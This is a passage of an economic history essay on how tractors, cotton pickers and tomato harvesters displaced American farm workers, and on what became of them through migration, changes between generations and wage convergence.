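Both industries use the same technology, but after 20 years the one with inelastic demand has lost 46% of its jobs, while the other has gained about 20%.

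*Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) shows that, in a simpler version with fixed wages, incomes and population, higher productivity adds jobs in an industry only if the price elasticity of demand is above one. If competition passes the whole saving on to customers, a 1% rise in productivity lowers the price by 1%. The industry then needs more workers only if sales rise by more than 1%, and fewer if they rise by less.

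Employment in American cotton textiles grew during the nineteenth century even though output per worker rose nearly thirtyfold, because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. Bessen argues that cloth was expensive at first, which left many possible uses unmet. Most people will pay a high price for a first set of clothes, but they buy curtains only when cloth is cheap. Once cloth was cheap enough for most of these uses, further price cuts added little to sales. Production jobs in the industry that weaves broad cotton and synthetic cloth fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011, though imports also contributed, especially from the mid-1990s. Bessen expects the effect of AI on jobs in an industry to depend in the same way on how much demand grows as prices fall.

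Demand for food had little room to grow in this way. Steckel and White use an income elasticity of 0.2, in line with USDA estimates. They estimate that without farm engines, the country would have been about 9% poorer in 1954 but would have bought only 1.8% less food. They also consider the price elasticity low, so extra output mainly lowered farm prices, which benefited people who bought food.

Tractors also helped push prices down by freeing land that had fed horses and mules. These animals, including those in cities and mines, ate the crops from 93 million acres in 1915 but only 5 million in 1960. Farm horses and mules had also used about 80 million acres of pasture in 1910, most of which later went to cattle. Olmstead and Rhode think this extra land "almost surely" lowered crop and livestock prices and added to the farm troubles of the 1920s and 1930s. Their count of hours saved doesn't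 include any farmers who gave up farming because of those low prices.

### Did workers leave because of machines or better jobs?

Weak demand for food explains why farming needed fewer workers, but not why people left when they did. Official estimates of net movement off farms show large swings.

| | People leaving per year, net (thousands) | Share of the farm population (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1920–30 | 630 | 2.0 |
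| 1930–35 | 58 | 0.2 |
| 1935–40 | 708 | 2.3 |
| 1940–45 | 1,602 | 5.8 |
| 1945–50 | 677 | 2.8 |
| 1950–60 | 1,013 | 5.3 |
| 1960–70 | 694 | 5.6 |

These figures also include people who stayed in their homes after the land around them was no longer farmed and, from 1940, people who joined or left the armed forces.

By 1940, after the first burst of tractor buying, tractors made up most of the horsepower on farms, but the large fall in the farm population was still to come. In the early 1930s tractors were better than ever, but there was little work in the cities and almost no net migration from farms. During the war, by contrast, 1.6 million people a year left for the factories and the armed forces, despite the limits on tractor production. Some of them returned afterwards, which helps explain the low figure for 1945–50.

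This timing suggests that jobs elsewhere mattered a great deal, but it does not rule out machines pushing people off farms. In the 1920s, about 6.3 million more people left farms than moved to them, but the farm population fell by only 1.4 million because births exceeded deaths by almost 4.9 million. Some of those who left may well have lost their work to a tractor. *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?* (2019) uses differences in the crops that areas grew to estimate the tractor's local effect. For every ten farm residents whom the tractor could have affected in 1910, four had moved off the farm by 1930 and five by 1940, while manufacturing gained only two jobs over the same period. Timing is also less useful for separating the two causes after 1940, when city jobs were plentiful and the share of farms with a tractor was rising faster than before.

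Economists have tried to separate push from pull by looking at prices. Better farming methods (push) and better factories (pull) both move workers out of agriculture and raise wages, but their effects on prices differ. If factories improve faster, manufactured goods become cheaper compared with food, and if farms improve much faster, food becomes cheaper. Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke (2009) used this test in *Structural change out of Agriculture* and concluded that pull dominated in the United States before the First World War and push after the Second. In the later period, productivity (output for a given amount of labour, capital and other inputs) grew by 1.7% a year on farms and 1.4% elsewhere.

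That seems to conflict with the evidence from timing, since it attributes the years of fastest departure to push. But the test shows which sector was improving faster, not why a particular family left. The difference between 1.7% and 1.4% is also small, and productivity growth outside farming was still raising the wages a farm worker could earn in town. The published version, *Structural Change Out of Agriculture* (Alvarez-Cuadrado and Poschke, 2011), covers 12 industrialised countries and found that pull dominated until 1920 and push after 1960. That leaves open which dominated in the four decades between, when American farmers adopted the tractor.

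Farm pay provides evidence that other work pulled people off farms. If falling demand for farm workers had been the only cause, their pay should have dropped further behind everyone else's. Instead, it rose from about 20% of non-farm pay in 1880 to 35% in 1940 and 69% in 1980, according to Caselli and Coleman (2001), in *The U.S. Structural Transformation and Regional Convergence*. They first simulated an economy in which demand for food grew slowly and farm productivity grew fast. In that simulation, 33% of workers were still in farming in 1980, compared with 3% in reality, and farm pay collapsed relative to non-farm pay.

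Caselli and Coleman then made non-farm skills easier to acquire over time in their model, as school buses, better schools and the end of segregation might have done. This lowered the model's estimate of the share of workers in farming in 1980 to 10%. This version also reproduces the rise in farm pay, but they chose how much easier the skills became in order to match that rise, so the match is not an independent test. The improved employment estimate is better evidence that farming lost workers partly because its young people had gained other options.

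Push and pull also reinforced each other. *Business Cycle during Structural Change* (Storesletten, Zhao and Zilibotti, 2019) found that in countries with large but shrinking farm sectors, workers leave agriculture faster during booms and more slowly during recessions. In booms, output per worker also rises faster on farms than elsewhere. Rising wages gave American farmers a reason to buy tractors, as Manuelli and Seshadri showed with their model. Some of the hours that Olmstead and Rhode credit the tractor with saving were therefore hours for which farmers could no longer find or afford workers.

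Tractors probably eliminated between a quarter and two fifths of the farm jobs lost nationally by 1960, and engines of all kinds may have eliminated more than half. The tractor allowed the country to feed itself with far fewer farmers, but most of the decline in the farm population came after 1940, when people had somewhere better to go, so we can't conclude that machines forced that many people out. Cotton may be an exception, because landowners could remove sharecroppers whether or not the sharecroppers had other work.

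## How fast was displacement where it was fastest?

Farming's share of American employment fell by 0.45 percentage points a year between 1930 and 1960, when it stood at about 8%, and by 0.48 points a year between 1945 and 1970. These yearly losses were small relative to the whole workforce but larger relative to farming itself. After 1945 farming lost about 5% of its remaining share each year, and between 1940 and 1959 the number of farm workers fell by about 4% a year.

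The national figures are averages over crops and regions that mechanised at different times. Cotton growers and California's tomato growers relied on large numbers of seasonal pickers until well after the Second World War, then switched to machines much faster than farms did on average.

### The cotton picker

In 1946 machines harvested 90% of the acreage of small grains such as wheat, but almost no cotton. Cotton bolls ripen over two or three months, so workers had to go through the same field two or three times. The machine that finally replaced them drew moistened, barbed spindles through the plant to pull the fibre out of the bolls. Its makers mounted it on the back of a Farmall, the tractor that had opened up the Corn Belt, and drove the tractor down the rows in reverse. International Harvester began commercial production in April 1948, as Grove and Heinicke (2003) recount in *Better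 Opportunities or Worse?*

California's cotton growers were among the first to buy mechanical harvesters. Bailey and Hedges, in *Economics of Mechanical Cotton Harvesting in the San Joaquin Valley, 1949*, reported that nearly 900 machines were harvesting about 15% of the valley's crop by that year. Nationally, machines passed 10% of the crop in 1951 and took about 16 more years to reach 90%, Heinicke and Grove (2008) found in *Machinery Has Completely Taken Over*. That was quick for a new technology, as the average time from 10% to 90% was 41 years in a survey of 265 cases that they cite. An International Harvester manager quoted by Invention & Technology put the machine-harvested share of the national crop at 96% in 1969.

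The table shows their dates alongside Grove and Heinicke's estimates of the cost of harvesting a pound of cotton, in 1960 prices. The hand-picking costs include recruitment, transport and housing as well as wages. The Delta states are Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Missouri.

| | Year machines passed 10% of the crop | Years from 10% to 90% | Cost in 1949, machine / hand (cents) | Cost in 1964, machine / hand (cents) |
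|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 1951 | 11 | 6.9 / 13.1 | 3.3 / 10.5 |
| Delta states | 1953 | 14 | 9.4 / 11.8 | 5.6 / 7.7 |
| Southeast | 1960 | 9 | 11.1 / 10.7 | 8.0 / 8.5 |
| United States | 1951 | 16 | n/a | n/a |

The change took longer nationally than in any of the three regions because the national figure combines places that started nearly a decade apart, with the West almost finished when the Southeast began.

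Costs explain most of the difference in starting dates. Western growers had about three times as many hours of harvesting weather as growers in the Delta and five times as many as those in the Southeast, so they could spread the price of a machine over far more cotton. In the Southeast, picking by machine cost more than picking by hand in nine of the twelve years from 1949 to 1960, so growers there had no financial reason to switch for most of the 1950s.

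The Delta is harder to explain. Machines were already cheaper there in 1949, yet the switch took 14 years, and large plantations with similar access to money and information made it at very different times. The Hopson plantation in Mississippi picked its whole crop with experimental machines from 1944, while Lee Wilson and Company, with 50,000 acres in Arkansas, did not start until the late 1950s. Some owners felt obliged to keep their workers and let the workforce shrink as people left. In their later article, though, Heinicke and Grove doubt that southern customs did much to slow adoption once the machine was on sale. The Southeast had much the same racial order and levels of schooling, and it mechanised faster than anywhere else. A more practical obstacle was that the best way to thin and weed cotton was still by hand until the late 1950s, so a planter who bought a picker still needed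 many of the same people in early summer.

### How the Delta lost its sharecroppers and then its day labourers

In *The economics of technological change and the demise of the sharecropper* (1967), the economist Richard Day based an account of the Delta on this unevenness between tasks, with displacement coming in two stages.

Tractors caused the first displacement. Once landowners could plough and plant with a tractor, they had little reason to keep a family and a mule on each plot all year. They still needed people to weed and pick, but only for some weeks at a time, and could hire them by the day. Resident sharecroppers therefore became seasonal wage workers, many of them living in nearby towns. In northern Arkansas, a substantial part of the harvest workforce came by bus from Memphis each day, according to *Labor Markets, Regional Diversity, and Cotton Harvest Mechanization* (Heinicke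 and Grove, 2005). Payments under the Agricultural Adjustment Act gave landowners another reason to let croppers go.

In the second stage, the picker and chemical weedkillers removed the seasonal work too. Growers applied one kind of weedkiller at planting, which could hold back weeds for about a month, and used others to kill the weeds that came up later. Neither the picker nor the chemicals would have been enough alone, and the federal government helped to bring them together. A 1946 law doubled the money for agricultural research, and publicly funded scientists adapted the cotton plant, the gins that clean the fibre and the methods of cultivation to suit the picker.

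Grove and Heinicke quote a tenant farmer in Humphreys County, Mississippi, who described the second stage. He said hand pickers had once picked the whole crop. After the machines arrived, around 1950, they picked only the ends of the rows, and later most of them picked nothing.

Census figures capture the first stage, the loss of tenancies, better than the second, the loss of seasonal picking work. In the ten leading cotton states of the South, the number of sharecroppers and tenants fell from 807,000 in 1950 to 113,000 in 1970, or about 9% a year. But a family that lost its plot and moved to town was no longer counted as a farm, even though its members might still pick cotton every autumn. If they later lost that work too, the number of farms did not change. Measuring displacement by the number of farms therefore dates it too early for such a family and misses the point at which the family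 lost its last income from cotton.

### Tomatoes after 1964

From 1942 the bracero programme allowed American farmers to hire Mexican workers on seasonal contracts. In California, growers of tomatoes for canning depended on immigrants for 80 to 90% of their labour. The programme ended in December 1964. That year machines harvested less than 5% of the state's processing tomatoes, and by 1968 they harvested about 95%.

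The change was fast largely because engineers and plant breeders at the University of California had already spent years developing a harvester and a tomato it could handle. The machine passed through a field only once, so the fruit had to ripen at the same time and be tough enough to survive the harvester. Both were ready when the braceros left. In 1965, harvesting by machine cost about $10 a ton, compared with about $17 by hand. Economists later judged that this saving was large enough that it could have compensated the displaced pickers.

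Harvest work shrank more slowly than the machines spread, because the early machines carried a crew who sorted the fruit as it came up. An acre that yielded 21.5 tons took 113 hours of labour to pick by hand and 61 hours by machine, so a grower who switched still needed more than half as much labour per acre. The harvester was also expensive and suited large fields. Between 1964 and 1975 the number of tomato growers fell from 1,072 to 845, while the average grower's tomato acreage rose from 132 to 354.

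### Which came first, the machines or the departures?

Tomato growers mechanised after losing their workers, and cotton growers may have done the same. Because machines displaced workers and the loss of workers also encouraged mechanisation, economists have looked for cases in which an outside event removed the workers.

The Mississippi flood of 1927 is one such case. The levees broke in 145 places and water covered 26,000 square miles. Many Black families spent months in Red Cross camps that local planters in effect controlled, where guards beat people who tried to leave. After the water fell, large numbers went north instead of returning to the plantations. *When the Levee Breaks* (Hornbeck and Naidu, 2013) studies 163 cotton counties in four states, comparing flooded counties with unflooded ones in the same state that had been similar before 1927. By 1930, the Black share of the population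 had fallen by about 14% in flooded counties relative to the others. In census records that follow individuals from 1920 to 1930, Black residents of flooded counties were 14 percentage points more likely to leave their county than Black residents of unflooded ones, while there was no clear difference among white residents.

In 1930 the value of farm machinery was still about the same in flooded and unflooded counties. By 1940, after allowing for differences in geography, it was about 46% higher in the flooded counties, and farms there were about 20% larger. Those counties also had about two and a half times as many tractors as they would have had without the flood, but tractors were so rare that this meant only one extra tractor for every 25 farms. By 1954 farms in the flooded counties were more than 80% larger than those in unflooded counties.

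Hornbeck and Naidu ran the same comparison along other southern rivers, which had not flooded, and found no similar change, so living near a river does not explain the result. New Deal spending does not explain it either. They also considered whether the flood had destroyed old equipment and led farmers to buy newer models. In that case the gap should have opened immediately and then narrowed, but it widened for decades. The later figures are less certain because other events could have affected the flooded counties differently by the 1950s.

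The total population of the flooded counties hardly fell, because white people moved in. But planters had lost a particular group of workers whom they could pay very little, so their labour became more expensive. Land values did not jump, as they should have if the flood had forced planters into a profitable way of farming that they had been overlooking. Their efforts to bring workers back suggest that they had found cheap labour more profitable than machines.

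The end of the bracero programme was a larger test of the same idea. The government excluded nearly half a million seasonal workers, expecting farmers to hire Americans at better pay. *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy* (Michael Clemens, Ethan Lewis and Hannah Postel, 2018) compared states that had relied heavily on braceros with states that had used few or none, before and after the exclusion. It found no measurable effect on farm wages or on the employment of American farm workers. Growers bought machines where suitable ones existed, as with tomatoes, and changed what they grew.

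The loss of workers can be enough to make farms adopt machines. Farms responded much faster in 1965, when the tomato harvester was ready, than in 1927, when no working cotton picker was on sale yet. Having a machine ready also limited how much the remaining workers gained from being scarce. But researchers chose both cases because an outside event had removed the workers, so the cases are poor evidence of how often workers left before machines arrived.

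In 1986, the economists Willis Peterson and Yoav Kislev attributed 79% of the reduction in hand picking of cotton to rising wages outside farming and only 21% to cheaper machine harvesting. Some people in the industry remembered it that way too. The founder of a farm machinery dealership in the Delta said in 1977 that the mechanical picker "did not displace workers, but did replace them".

Grove and Heinicke reached the opposite conclusion from what pickers were paid. If workers had mainly left for better jobs, growers would have had to pay more to keep the rest. But the real rate for picking a given weight of cotton fell by 31% between 1949 and 1964, about twice as much as the price of cotton. There is little evidence that pickers made up the loss by picking faster, though an 81% rise in cotton yields over the period might have helped them do so. Heinicke and Grove's regional article reports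 only a slight rise in picking speed in Arizona, and complaints from Delta growers that pickers were getting slower.

To measure each cause, Grove and Heinicke estimated the supply of and demand for hand picking in 12 states from 1949 to 1964. The simplest version of their calculation for machines runs as follows:

yearly fall in hand picking due to cheaper machines = yearly fall in machine cost × response of hand picking to machine cost

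Hand picking of cotton fell by 9.3% a year, enough to remove about three quarters of it in 15 years. The real cost of machine harvesting fell by 4.04% a year, and each 1% fall reduced the quantity of hand-picked cotton by 1.29%. Cheaper machines therefore reduced hand picking by about 5.2% a year, which is 56% of the total decline. Grove and Heinicke also favour estimates that put the machines' share at 47% and 65%. They attribute at most 26% of the decline to non-farm wages.

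Grove and Heinicke trace the disagreement partly to data. Peterson and Kislev began their analysis in 1930, 18 years before International Harvester sold its first commercial picking machine, so they had to construct a price for machine picking in the early years by assuming it had kept a fixed ratio to the price of harvesting wheat. Grove and Heinicke also assume that a heavier cotton crop makes growers want more pickers, an effect Peterson and Kislev left out. When Grove and Heinicke leave it out too, the share they attribute to machines drops to 10% and the share for non-farm wages rises to 26%, close to Peterson and Kislev's balance between the two.

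This result depends too heavily on one assumption to be secure, even though Grove and Heinicke's assumption is the more sensible one. Yields, machine costs and city wages all followed steady trends over these years, so their effects are hard to tell apart. In the simplest version of the model, higher city wages appear to have slightly increased hand picking, which cannot be right, so outside jobs probably mattered more than that version implies. The fall in picking pay is better evidence because it does not depend on the model, and it is hard to reconcile with workers leaving mainly for something better.

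The two accounts may also describe different years. Grove and Heinicke accept that Peterson and Kislev could be right about the 1940s, when the war took workers away and real pay for picking cotton more than doubled. The labour shortage made growers want a mechanical picker, which gave manufacturers a reason to finish developing it. Once the machine was on sale and getting cheaper every year, it replaced workers who had stayed.

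Federal policy also reduced the demand for pickers. Under the Soil Bank, which operated from 1956 to 1958 and again in 1964, the government paid farmers to take land out of crops such as cotton. In 1958 they withdrew 4.9 million acres, 29% of the area they had planted two years earlier. Grove and Heinicke estimate that, after allowing for other causes, hand picking fell in the Soil Bank years by about one and a half times the average annual decline. The effect was concentrated in the South. Growers in Georgia planted only 43% of the cotton acreage the government allowed them in 1958, while those in California and Arizona planted more than 90%. Almost nobody in Georgia owned a machine yet, but a picker there could lose work in a single season because the government had paid the landowner to take land out of cotton.

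When picking machines reached the Southeast, they spread faster than they had anywhere else. Growers in the West and the Delta had spent a decade working out how to combine tractors, weedkillers and picking machines, and southeastern growers could copy the whole system once it was profitable. In 1960, after the machines had been on sale elsewhere for twelve years, little had changed for hand pickers in South Carolina. The machines' share of the state's crop then passed 10% in 1961 and reached 90% eight years later. Hand picking almost disappeared from the state in those eight years, while farming's share of national employment fell by three or four percentage points.

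## What became of the displaced workers?

Crop and farm statistics show when hand picking ended, but not what the pickers did next. To find out what happened to people who left farm work, economists trace individuals from one census to another by name, age and birthplace. This method usually leaves out women, because most changed their surname when they married, and it can't follow anyone who died between censuses. The studies that trace farm workers end in 1940, before the mechanical cotton picker went on sale, so they cover people who lived through the arrival of the tractor and the Depression.

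### Farm workers and farm boys in the Midwest

Eisner (2021), in *Essays on Labor and Employment in the Macroeconomy*, followed men who lived in ten Midwestern states in 1910 to the censuses of 1930 and 1940. Eisner predicted each county's tractor numbers from the crops it grew in 1910, because early tractors suited wheat, rye and hay better than corn. Using actual tractor numbers could mislead, since the most productive farmers may have bought tractors first. Eisner then checked whether the gap between men in farming and men in other work in the same county was wider in counties whose crops suited tractors.

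The table shows the results, in percentage points, for an increase of 0.17 tractors per 100 acres of farmland. If Midwestern farms were of average size for the country, the region had roughly that density of tractors in 1930, when 26% of its farms had a tractor.

| Change compared with non-farm neighbours | Men working in farming in 1910, by 1930 | The same, by 1940 | Boys under 18 living on farms in 1910, by 1930 | The same, by 1940 |
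|---|---|---|---|---|
| In work | −2.7 | −0.7 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| Out of the labour force | +3.2 | +0.8 | no clear effect | no clear effect |
| In farm work | no clear effect | +1.1 | +6.5 | +5.6 |
| In manufacturing | −0.4 | −0.9 | no clear effect | −1.7 |
| Moved to another county | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect | −1.3 |

With as many tractors as the Midwest actually had, men already in farming were about 3 percentage points less likely to be working in 1930. Most of those who lost work had left the labour force altogether, and the farming men were no more likely than their neighbours to have moved away. Eisner describes the loss of work as large, but that description is based on an estimate for one extra tractor per 100 acres, which would mean more tractors than farms.

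Even this modest effect is uncertain. A man of 45 in 1910 was 65 by 1930, so some of those who stopped working may have retired a little early. Eisner also ran the same comparison for 1900 to 1910, when there were hardly any tractors, and found sizeable differences in adult employment then too. And if wheat, rye and hay affected workers only through tractors, each crop should give about the same estimate, but for adult employment the estimates differ.

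The result for farm boys is larger. Boys who grew up on farms where tractors spread were more likely to be farming as adults. Eisner's explanation is that the tractor changed the skills a farm needed, and that young people could learn the new skills while older workers could not. Interviews with Minnesota farmers offer some support, but they date from the 1980s, and the skills the farmers mention include marketing and drawing up a cash-flow statement. The tractor may also have made the family farm more worth inheriting.

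Staying did not necessarily leave these boys better off. By 1940 they were less likely to have attended high school than non-farm boys from the same county, and they earned about $73 a year less in wages at the tractor density used in the table. They were more likely to have income from other sources, as people who run their own farms do, but the census did not record how much.

These findings seem to conflict with *Have Robots Taken All of Our Jobs Before?*, Eisner's earlier version of the same project, in which four of every ten farm residents exposed to the tractor had moved off the farm by 1930. That figure describes local labour markets, while the later results follow individual men and compare them with their neighbours. A county's farm population can shrink even if farmers' sons stay, as long as older people stop working and fewer outsiders come in. Eisner's later work suggests that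 this happened, because boys who did not live on farms in 1910 became less likely to take up farm work where tractors spread.

### From farm to farm in the Depression

Workers who left farms in the 1920s could look for jobs in growing towns, but those who left after 1929 mostly could not. Boone and Wilse-Samson (2023), in *Structural Change and Internal Labor Migration*, linked the 1930 and 1940 census records of 9.3 million men, about 2.3 million of whom lived on farms in 1930. The 1940 census also asked where people had lived in 1935, so the linked records show where each man lived in 1930, 1935 and 1940.

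Boone and Wilse-Samson used a county's ruggedness, or the average slope of its land, to measure how well it suited machinery. Tractors worked best on level ground, and in 1930 rugged rural counties had fewer of them and less farm equipment of every kind. Farmers' fortunes in the 1930s also could not have changed the slope of the land. Boone and Wilse-Samson then compared counties within the same state to see whether people moved towards rugged land or away from it.

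Between 1930 and 1935 people moved towards steeper land. A ten-percentage-point increase in a county's average slope, about the typical difference between counties, raised the farm population by about 5% over the five years and the share of farms that had taken in someone from a town by 1.5 percentage points. Where the share of farms with tractors was 16 points higher, the share with newcomers was 5.8 points lower.

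Men who already lived on farms were more likely to leave the flatter counties. A similar difference in slope raised their chance of moving to another county by 1.9 percentage points but had no effect on their chance of leaving farms for town. Many of the people who left mechanised counties therefore went to farms in other counties, where land was worth less and each person produced less.

Few of the newcomers seem to have gone there for a job. Farms in rugged counties did not hire more labourers than those in flat ones, after allowing for how many they had employed before. But the value of vegetables that farm families grew for themselves rose faster there, and relatives did more of the farm work. Unemployment was no higher in rugged counties than in flat ones in 1930, but it was higher by 1937. Boone and Wilse-Samson conclude that people were using these farms as insurance when little public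 relief was available. Some seem to have gone home to their families, since men who moved from town to a farm were more likely to be living in the state of their birth afterwards. More town residents also moved to farms in counties with a larger share of factory workers in durable goods such as cars and machinery, for which demand had fallen furthest.

Boone and Wilse-Samson examined every decade from 1860 to 1940 and found that rugged rural counties gained population relative to flat ones only in the 1930s, so the pattern was specific to the slump. Droughts and differences in crops do not explain it. New Deal farm payments do not fully explain it either, because much of the movement came before they began. Accounting for the payments does, however, make some of the estimates a good deal smaller.

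It is harder to show that tractors caused the departures. Flat counties also had larger farms, more hired workers and closer ties to markets, so they may have suffered more from the collapse in crop prices. Boone and Wilse-Samson treat slope as a measure of this whole style of farming, not of tractors alone. Their regional estimates are another reason for caution. Flat land made both Black and white farm residents in the South more likely to leave, but it had no clear effect on white farm residents in the North, even though northern farms had most of the tractors.

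Tenancy better explains the southern departures. Farm populations fell most where many farmers were tenants, and people who owned their homes were much less likely to leave than those who did not. A family that owned its land could stop selling crops and live off its garden until prices recovered. A tenant could do this only if the landowner allowed it. The regional difference also helps explain why Eisner, who studied only the Midwest, found little sign that tractors made farm workers move.

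Many people took temporary refuge in living off the land. The share of the linked men who lived on farms rose from 25.1% in 1930 to 26.5% in 1935, then fell to 22.5% in 1940. During the war, factories and shipyards were hiring, so people who left farm work had an alternative to a poorer farm. National totals can't show how a particular displaced worker fared in those years.

### How much happened between generations

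Vindas Quesada (2019), in *Essays on Economic Growth and Structural Transformation*, worked with Bart Hobijn and Todd Schoellman to measure how much of the American decline came from older farmers retiring while young people went into other work. They divided the fall in farming's share of employment into two parts:

change in farming's share = change within generations + change from one generation replacing another

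The figures in this example are illustrative, not historical. Each generation makes up a third of the workforce.

| Share working in farming (%) | At the start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest generation | 40 | retired |
| Middle generation | 30 | 27 |
| Youngest generation | 20 | 17 |
| New entrants | not yet working | 10 |
| Whole workforce | 30 | 18 |

Farming's share of workers falls by 12 percentage points. People who left farming during their careers account for two of those points, because two of the three generations each lost 3 points, an average of 2 across all three. The other ten come from retirement, since 40% of the retired workers farmed and only 10% of the new workers replacing them do.

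Using census records from 1870 to 2010, Vindas Quesada and his co-authors found that replacement accounted for 71% of the movement of American workers out of agriculture. The figure was 36% for manufacturing and 41% for services, so the decline in farm labour depended more on young people going elsewhere than changes in the other sectors did. In 59 other countries, replacement accounted for 66% of the change in agriculture. Schoellman and Hobijn (2017), in *Structural Transformation by Cohort*, found that when people did change sector during their careers, half of this movement took place by age 30 and most of it by 40.

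Older workers may stay in farming because changing sector is hard for them, or younger ones may leave because their skills are worth more elsewhere. In *The Human Side of Structural Transformation*, Porzio, Rossi and Santangelo (2021) tried to separate these explanations using census data on men in 52 countries. In a simple calculation, differences between generations accounted for 56% of the decline in agricultural employment. The share fell to 38% once they allowed for older men's difficulty in changing sector.

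Porzio and colleagues attribute much of the remaining difference to schooling, which pays off more outside farming. Generations that had an extra year of school were about 10% less likely to work in agriculture than their country's trend predicted. In Mozambique, where the war of independence disrupted schools between 1964 and 1975, children of school age then were more likely to become farm workers than the trend implied. The overall effect is smaller than the 38% suggests, because when fewer young people want farm work, farm pay and food prices rise, which keeps other people in farming. After allowing for this, Porzio and colleagues estimate that better-educated generations explain about 20% of the decline.

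The American figure of 71% is an average over 140 years, and the decline after 1940 was too fast for retirement alone to explain. Farm employment fell by 53% between 1940 and 1959. If the workers' ages had been evenly spread over a 45-year working life, retirement would have removed about 42% of them, even if no young person had started farming. The true share may be somewhat higher, because farmers were often older than other workers. But many young people did start farming in those years, so a considerable number of existing workers must have left in mid-career.

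The change could have been painful even if replacement accounts for a large share of it. If a landowner evicted a sharecropper's family and the twelve-year-old son later found a factory job, the calculation would count him as a member of a new generation that had not entered farming, whether or not the family had wanted to leave. A large share for replacement is also consistent with Eisner's finding that farm boys in tractor counties tended to stay. Those boys were more likely to farm than their neighbours were, while young people nationally were turning to other work.

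Young people also need to see the change coming. In a model by Vindas Quesada and his co-authors, the cost of retraining speeds up movement between sectors, because workers who know that switching later will be expensive choose a growing industry at the start of their careers. These early choices more than make up for the drop in later switching. If the change suddenly accelerates, people who have already chosen an industry can't plan ahead in this way. More workers then crowd into services, which lowers pay there for decades and does most harm to the prospects of older service workers. This result comes from a simulation, but its assumption that older workers find it harder to switch fits the ages at which people actually changed sector.

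### What Black migrants gained by going north

About 90% of African Americans lived in the South in 1910, and about half did in 1970. This movement to the North and West, known as the Great Migration, began on a large scale during the First World War. Wages had been higher in the North for decades, but industrial employers there had mostly refused to hire Black workers except to break strikes. The war increased demand for labour and cut off immigration from Europe, and many northern firms recruited in the South for the first time. By 1930 about a quarter of southern-born Black men in their thirties lived outside the region.

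Comparing migrants with those who stayed could exaggerate the gains from moving, because the most capable or ambitious workers may have been the ones who left. To address this, Collins and Wanamaker (2013), in *Selection and Economic Gains in the Great Migration of African Americans*, traced more than 5,000 Black southern men from 1910 to 1930. This let them compare older men's earnings before and after the move, and younger men who went north with brothers who stayed.

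The men who left had slightly better prospects to begin with, but this accounts for little of the difference. Collins and Wanamaker estimate that moving raised earnings by roughly 80 to 100% (60 to 70 log points). The census did not record income until 1940, so they assigned each man the typical earnings for his occupation, industry, race and region. Their estimate would therefore miss any gap in pay between migrants and other Black workers in the same northern jobs. It also leaves out the cost of moving and the value of escaping segregation and mob violence.

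These gains reached beyond a small elite. Collins and Wanamaker (2015) later compared Black and white southerners in *The Great Migration in Black and White* and found that people of many backgrounds migrated. Black men responded more strongly than white men to labour demand and manufacturing jobs, but distance also deterred them more. Differences in background, including where they came from, did not explain why Black and white migrants chose different destinations.

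Most of the men in the earlier study had gone north before many tractors reached cotton farms. Their earnings show what a southern farm worker could gain when northern industry was hiring, but not what happened to a sharecropper whose landowner replaced him with a machine. The larger wave of migration, about four million people between 1940 and 1970, is more relevant to displacement by machines. *Can you move to opportunity?* (Derenoncourt, 2022) cites the economic historian Leah Boustan's estimate that going north nearly doubled migrants' wages compared with those of people who stayed. This figure is also an average for all migrants, whether or not they had lost their work, and it does not show how displaced workers who remained in the South fared.

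Some migrants returned to the South. In Boone and Wilse-Samson's linked records, 17% of Black men living in the North in 1930 were in the South by 1935, while 9.5% of Black southern men had gone north. Two thirds of the northern Black men who moved to a farm in those years chose one in the South, compared with about 5% of northern white men. These figures probably overstate the return. Many Black men in the North had come from the South, so a researcher who linked one of them to the wrong man with the same name and birthplace would often find that man still living there and count a return that never happened. More Black men moved south than north in the records for 1935 to 1940, which are more reliable on this point because the census asked people where they had lived five years before.

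Despite their higher wages, Black migrants to northern cities died younger than people from the Deep South who had stayed there, according to research by the economist Dan Black and colleagues, which Derenoncourt cites. The gains for later generations depended on how northern cities responded to the migrants. In 1940, Black teenagers from families with average education stayed at school longer in the North than in the South. By the 2000s, some of the northern places that had offered Black children the best prospects were among the worst.

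To test whether the migration had contributed to this change, Derenoncourt compared northern areas that received different numbers of migrants. Migrants may have avoided cities already in decline, or been drawn to cities whose prospects were about to worsen, and either could distort the comparison. Derenoncourt therefore predicted arrivals from conditions in the South, such as how much cotton a county grew, and from the northern cities where earlier migrants from that county had settled.

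Poorer children later had worse prospects in areas that received more migrants. A typical difference between areas in the growth of the Black population reduced the adult income of children from low-income families by about 11%. Derenoncourt estimates that changes caused by the migration explain 27% of the present gap in upward mobility between Black and white families in the urban North. The harm fell mainly on Black men. The effects on Black women's earnings were much smaller, and there was no clear effect on white men from poor families.

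White families responded to the migrants by leaving mixed neighbourhoods and public schools. From the late 1960s, the cities that had received the most migrants had more severe riots, and later more murders and higher imprisonment rates. Their governments spent more on policing but not on education, health or infrastructure. Derenoncourt considers these changes plausible causes of the lost mobility, though the data can't show how much each contributed.

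The loss of factory jobs does not seem to be the main explanation, even though many migrants had settled in manufacturing centres. Derenoncourt's results hold after allowing for each area's dependence on manufacturing in 1940 and for later changes in its industries. If factory closures had been the main cause, white men from poor families should have suffered more than they did. The arrival of white southerners in the same cities did not reduce Black children's prospects, which suggests that the cities were responding to the migrants' race.

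Derenoncourt's estimates compare places, so they do not show whether a particular migrant's grandchildren would have been better off if the family had stayed in the South. Many probably benefited from their grandparents' higher earnings. But Black children raised in the North now do no better as adults than those raised in the South.

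## Did farm wages and southern wages catch up?

The linked records that trace individual farm workers stop in 1940, but figures for average pay continue almost to the present. The pay gaps between farm and non-farm workers and between the South and the North both narrowed over the twentieth century, a process economists call wage convergence. Neither gap closed completely, and the regional one has widened again since 1980.

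Caselli and Coleman calculated the figures below up to 1980. Kim and Lee repeated their work and extended it to 2020 in *The US structural transformation and regional convergence* (2024). "North" here means the Northeast, from Maine to Maryland.

| Average pay, as a percentage | 1880 | 1900 | 1920 | 1940 | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm pay relative to non-farm pay | 20 | 21 | 32 | 35 | 51 | 69 | 71 | 68 |
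| South relative to North | 41 | 44 | 59 | 60 | 78 | 90 | 83 | 80 |
| Midwest relative to North | 82 | 89 | 90 | 84 | 96 | 100 | 86 | 82 |

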